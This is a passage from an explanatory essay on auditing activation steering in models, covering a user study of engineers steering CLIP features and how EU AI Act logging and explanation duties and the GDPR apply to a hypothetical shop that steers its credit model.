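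Both models in the study are small, and the findings may not hold for a stronger auditor. Yoo didn't test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. Internal evidence was also unlikely to help with this task, because the right answer depended on what the passage required and not on how Gemma processed it. In a dispute about the refund reply, the internals are the subject of the investigation, so the record is bound to matter more.

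The control is still worth copying. The shop could give a reviewer the record of a different reply, which lists a different feature and different probabilities, and ask the reviewer to explain the refund. If the reviewer explains it just as confidently, the original explanation didn't depend on the record.

### Engineers who could test their explanations

Reviewers may do better if they can change the model themselves instead of relying on a written record. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers while they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Seven had never used steering.

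Each participant had two tasks. In one, CLIP misclassified an image because someone had placed a misleading word on it. In the other, it tended to assign a lower-status job when a woman replaced a man in the picture. Participants first saw a list of SAE features, ranked by an attribution score, with labels and example images. They then got a slider for each feature, with the update rule

a' = a(1 + m)

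where a is the feature's value and m runs from −1, which removes the feature, to 1, which doubles it.

Without the sliders for changing features, all eight participants looked for connections between features and predictions. With the sliders, all eight changed a feature and interpreted the result at least once, and six stated beforehand what they expected. Six also said they now based their trust on how the model had responded. Before using the sliders, the two who expressed strong trust had based it on how plausible the explanations seemed. One participant reduced the probability of "zebra" from 72% to 11% by suppressing features for text, and then raised "banana" to 80%.

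Seven participants relied on suppression, and two amplified features. Labarta and colleagues suggest that the interface encouraged suppression by ranking features by how much they contributed to the wrong answer. The update rule may also have played a part, since it multiplies a feature's value and so leaves a value of 0 unchanged. A slider like this couldn't have amplified feature 4,217 at the token "a", where its value was 0.

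Suppressing a feature that the model activated by itself is a removal test, so a changed prediction is evidence that the model was using the feature for that image. It is not "a proof for the hypothesis", as one participant called it, because nobody checked whether suppressing unrelated features would also have changed the prediction. Another participant corrected the prediction for the first image on the fourth attempt without having recognized the problem or found the feature responsible, so someone can correct a prediction without being able to explain the error. Five participants acknowledged limits to their causal claims without being asked, and three pointed out that correcting one image doesn't show that the correction works on others.

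All eight experts corrected both errors, in an average of 2.1 attempts for the first task and 1.5 for the second. But the errors were easy to spot, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the sliders second, so practice may explain part of the change in reasoning. Because the study involved experts working on images, it can't show how a customer or a regulator would use a record of steered text.

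Only one of the eight machine learning engineers understood that the slider multiplied the feature's value. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, one compared it to further training and one thought it contrasted features. If engineers misread the update rule while using it, a customer is unlikely to learn much from "h' = h + 6d". A sentence such as "We made the assistant more likely to offer refunds, and this setting was active when it answered you" would be more useful, if tests support it.

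### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains duties to keep logs and to explain decisions, and its data protection law adds another duty to explain. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the AI Act, postponed several of these duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026. The main provisions are:

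| Provision | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
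| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026, with little practical effect so far |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | Organizations explain the logic of automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |

A provider develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it. The kettle dispute probably falls outside all of these rules, because a shop's customer service isn't among the fields covered by Annex III. Those fields include employment, education and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

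But assessing people's creditworthiness is. Suppose the shop also sells on installments and uses the same model to decide whether to accept each applicant. To reduce losses, an engineer amplifies a feature labeled "unpaid debts".

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging, but it does not require the provider to show what caused an output. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the purpose of the logs is "a level of traceability" that suits the system's intended use. The system must be able to log events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its release, and to monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

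The article doesn't mention activations, but it refers to substantial modifications, which could include some interventions. The Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, covers a change after release that the provider had not planned for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the engineer starts amplifying "unpaid debts" a year after that assessment and the model begins to reject applicants unfairly, the change could well meet this definition, and the log would then have to be able to record it.

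One entry for the new setting would probably be enough. It is harder to argue that the Act requires an entry for every token in a system such as Control Reinforcement Learning, which picks a new feature for each token. If steering was part of the design from the start, it isn't a modification, and the argument for logging it has to be based on monitoring.

Current logging practice doesn't fill this gap. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* says that logs typically contain inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that these are insufficient where people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. An engineer could address this criticism and still not log any interventions on activations. aai-institute's engineering guide, *Record-Keeping*, recommends logging each run of the model so that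 engineers can find inputs that lead to unwanted behavior. It also recommends unique identifiers for data sets and for the process that built the model. Such a log could easily include the hash of an intervention record.

Technical standards could settle how much detail is appropriate. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing a standard for logging AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. Systems that follow it would be presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act only if the standard were harmonized, which includes being referenced in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the late arrival of standards as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

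Articles 19 and 26(6) set how long logs must be kept but don't add to what they must contain. Both cover only logs under the organization's control. If the shop rents its model from another company that steers it on its own servers, the shop's logs may contain nothing about the steering. The six-month minimum is also short for a credit dispute. If an applicant complains in the eighth month, the shop may already have lawfully deleted the log.

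Many existing systems may remain exempt after these duties take effect. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to the operators of a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Suppose the shop's credit assistant goes into service in March 2027 and the engineer first amplifies "unpaid debts" in January 2028. If that counts as a significant change in design, the duties begin then, and the dated intervention record is the best evidence of when it happened, which gives the shop a reason not to keep one.

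### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation, but does not require anyone to keep records. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of the decision's main elements, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). The right applies to the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure.

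For high-risk systems, the Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, and the exemption in Article 111(2) covers deployers too. On a plain reading, an applicant who invoked Article 86 today would struggle to show that the shop's system counts as high-risk. Courts don't have to accept that reading, and it may be disputed because Article 86 applies before the classification rules do.

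The "role" of the system could mean its place in the procedure, such as making a recommendation that an employee then confirmed. A trace can establish that. It could also mean how much the recommendation mattered, which requires a causal account, because the employee might have rejected the applicant anyway. The "main elements" of a decision are most naturally its main reasons, such as a low income. Neither phrase requires the shop to disclose an activation or a feature number. But if the model recommended rejection because "unpaid debts" had been amplified, an explanation that mentioned only the applicant's income would omit something important about the system's role.

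Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved in decisions made solely by automated means. This right is narrower in one respect than Article 86, which also covers decisions that a person makes using the output. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn the personal data into the result.

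The Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, because neither would be concise and intelligible. Giving the applicant a full intervention record would therefore not meet it either. The Court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That would explain the causal effect of the person's data, but not the effect of the intervention.

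Invented figures for the credit example show the difference. The shop accepts an applicant if the model gives "accept" a probability above 0.5:

| Monthly income | Without the intervention | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| €1,800 | 0.70, accepted | 0.30, rejected |
| €2,300 | 0.85, accepted | 0.75, accepted |

An applicant who earns €1,800 is rejected. To follow the Court's example, the shop varies the income with the intervention left on, and correctly tells the applicant that €2,300 would have been enough. It doesn't mention that the applicant would also have been accepted at €1,800 if the engineer hadn't amplified "unpaid debts". The applicant could argue that the intervention is part of the procedure actually used, so the shop must describe it in plain words. The judgment gives some support to that argument, but it concerned credit scoring, not steered language models.

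The shop might refuse to give details because its settings are a trade secret. If so, the Court requires it to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. The full intervention record is useful to them, though it would not help the applicant as an explanation. An authority can appoint an expert to replay the decision with the intervention off, which could show that the same applicant would have been accepted.
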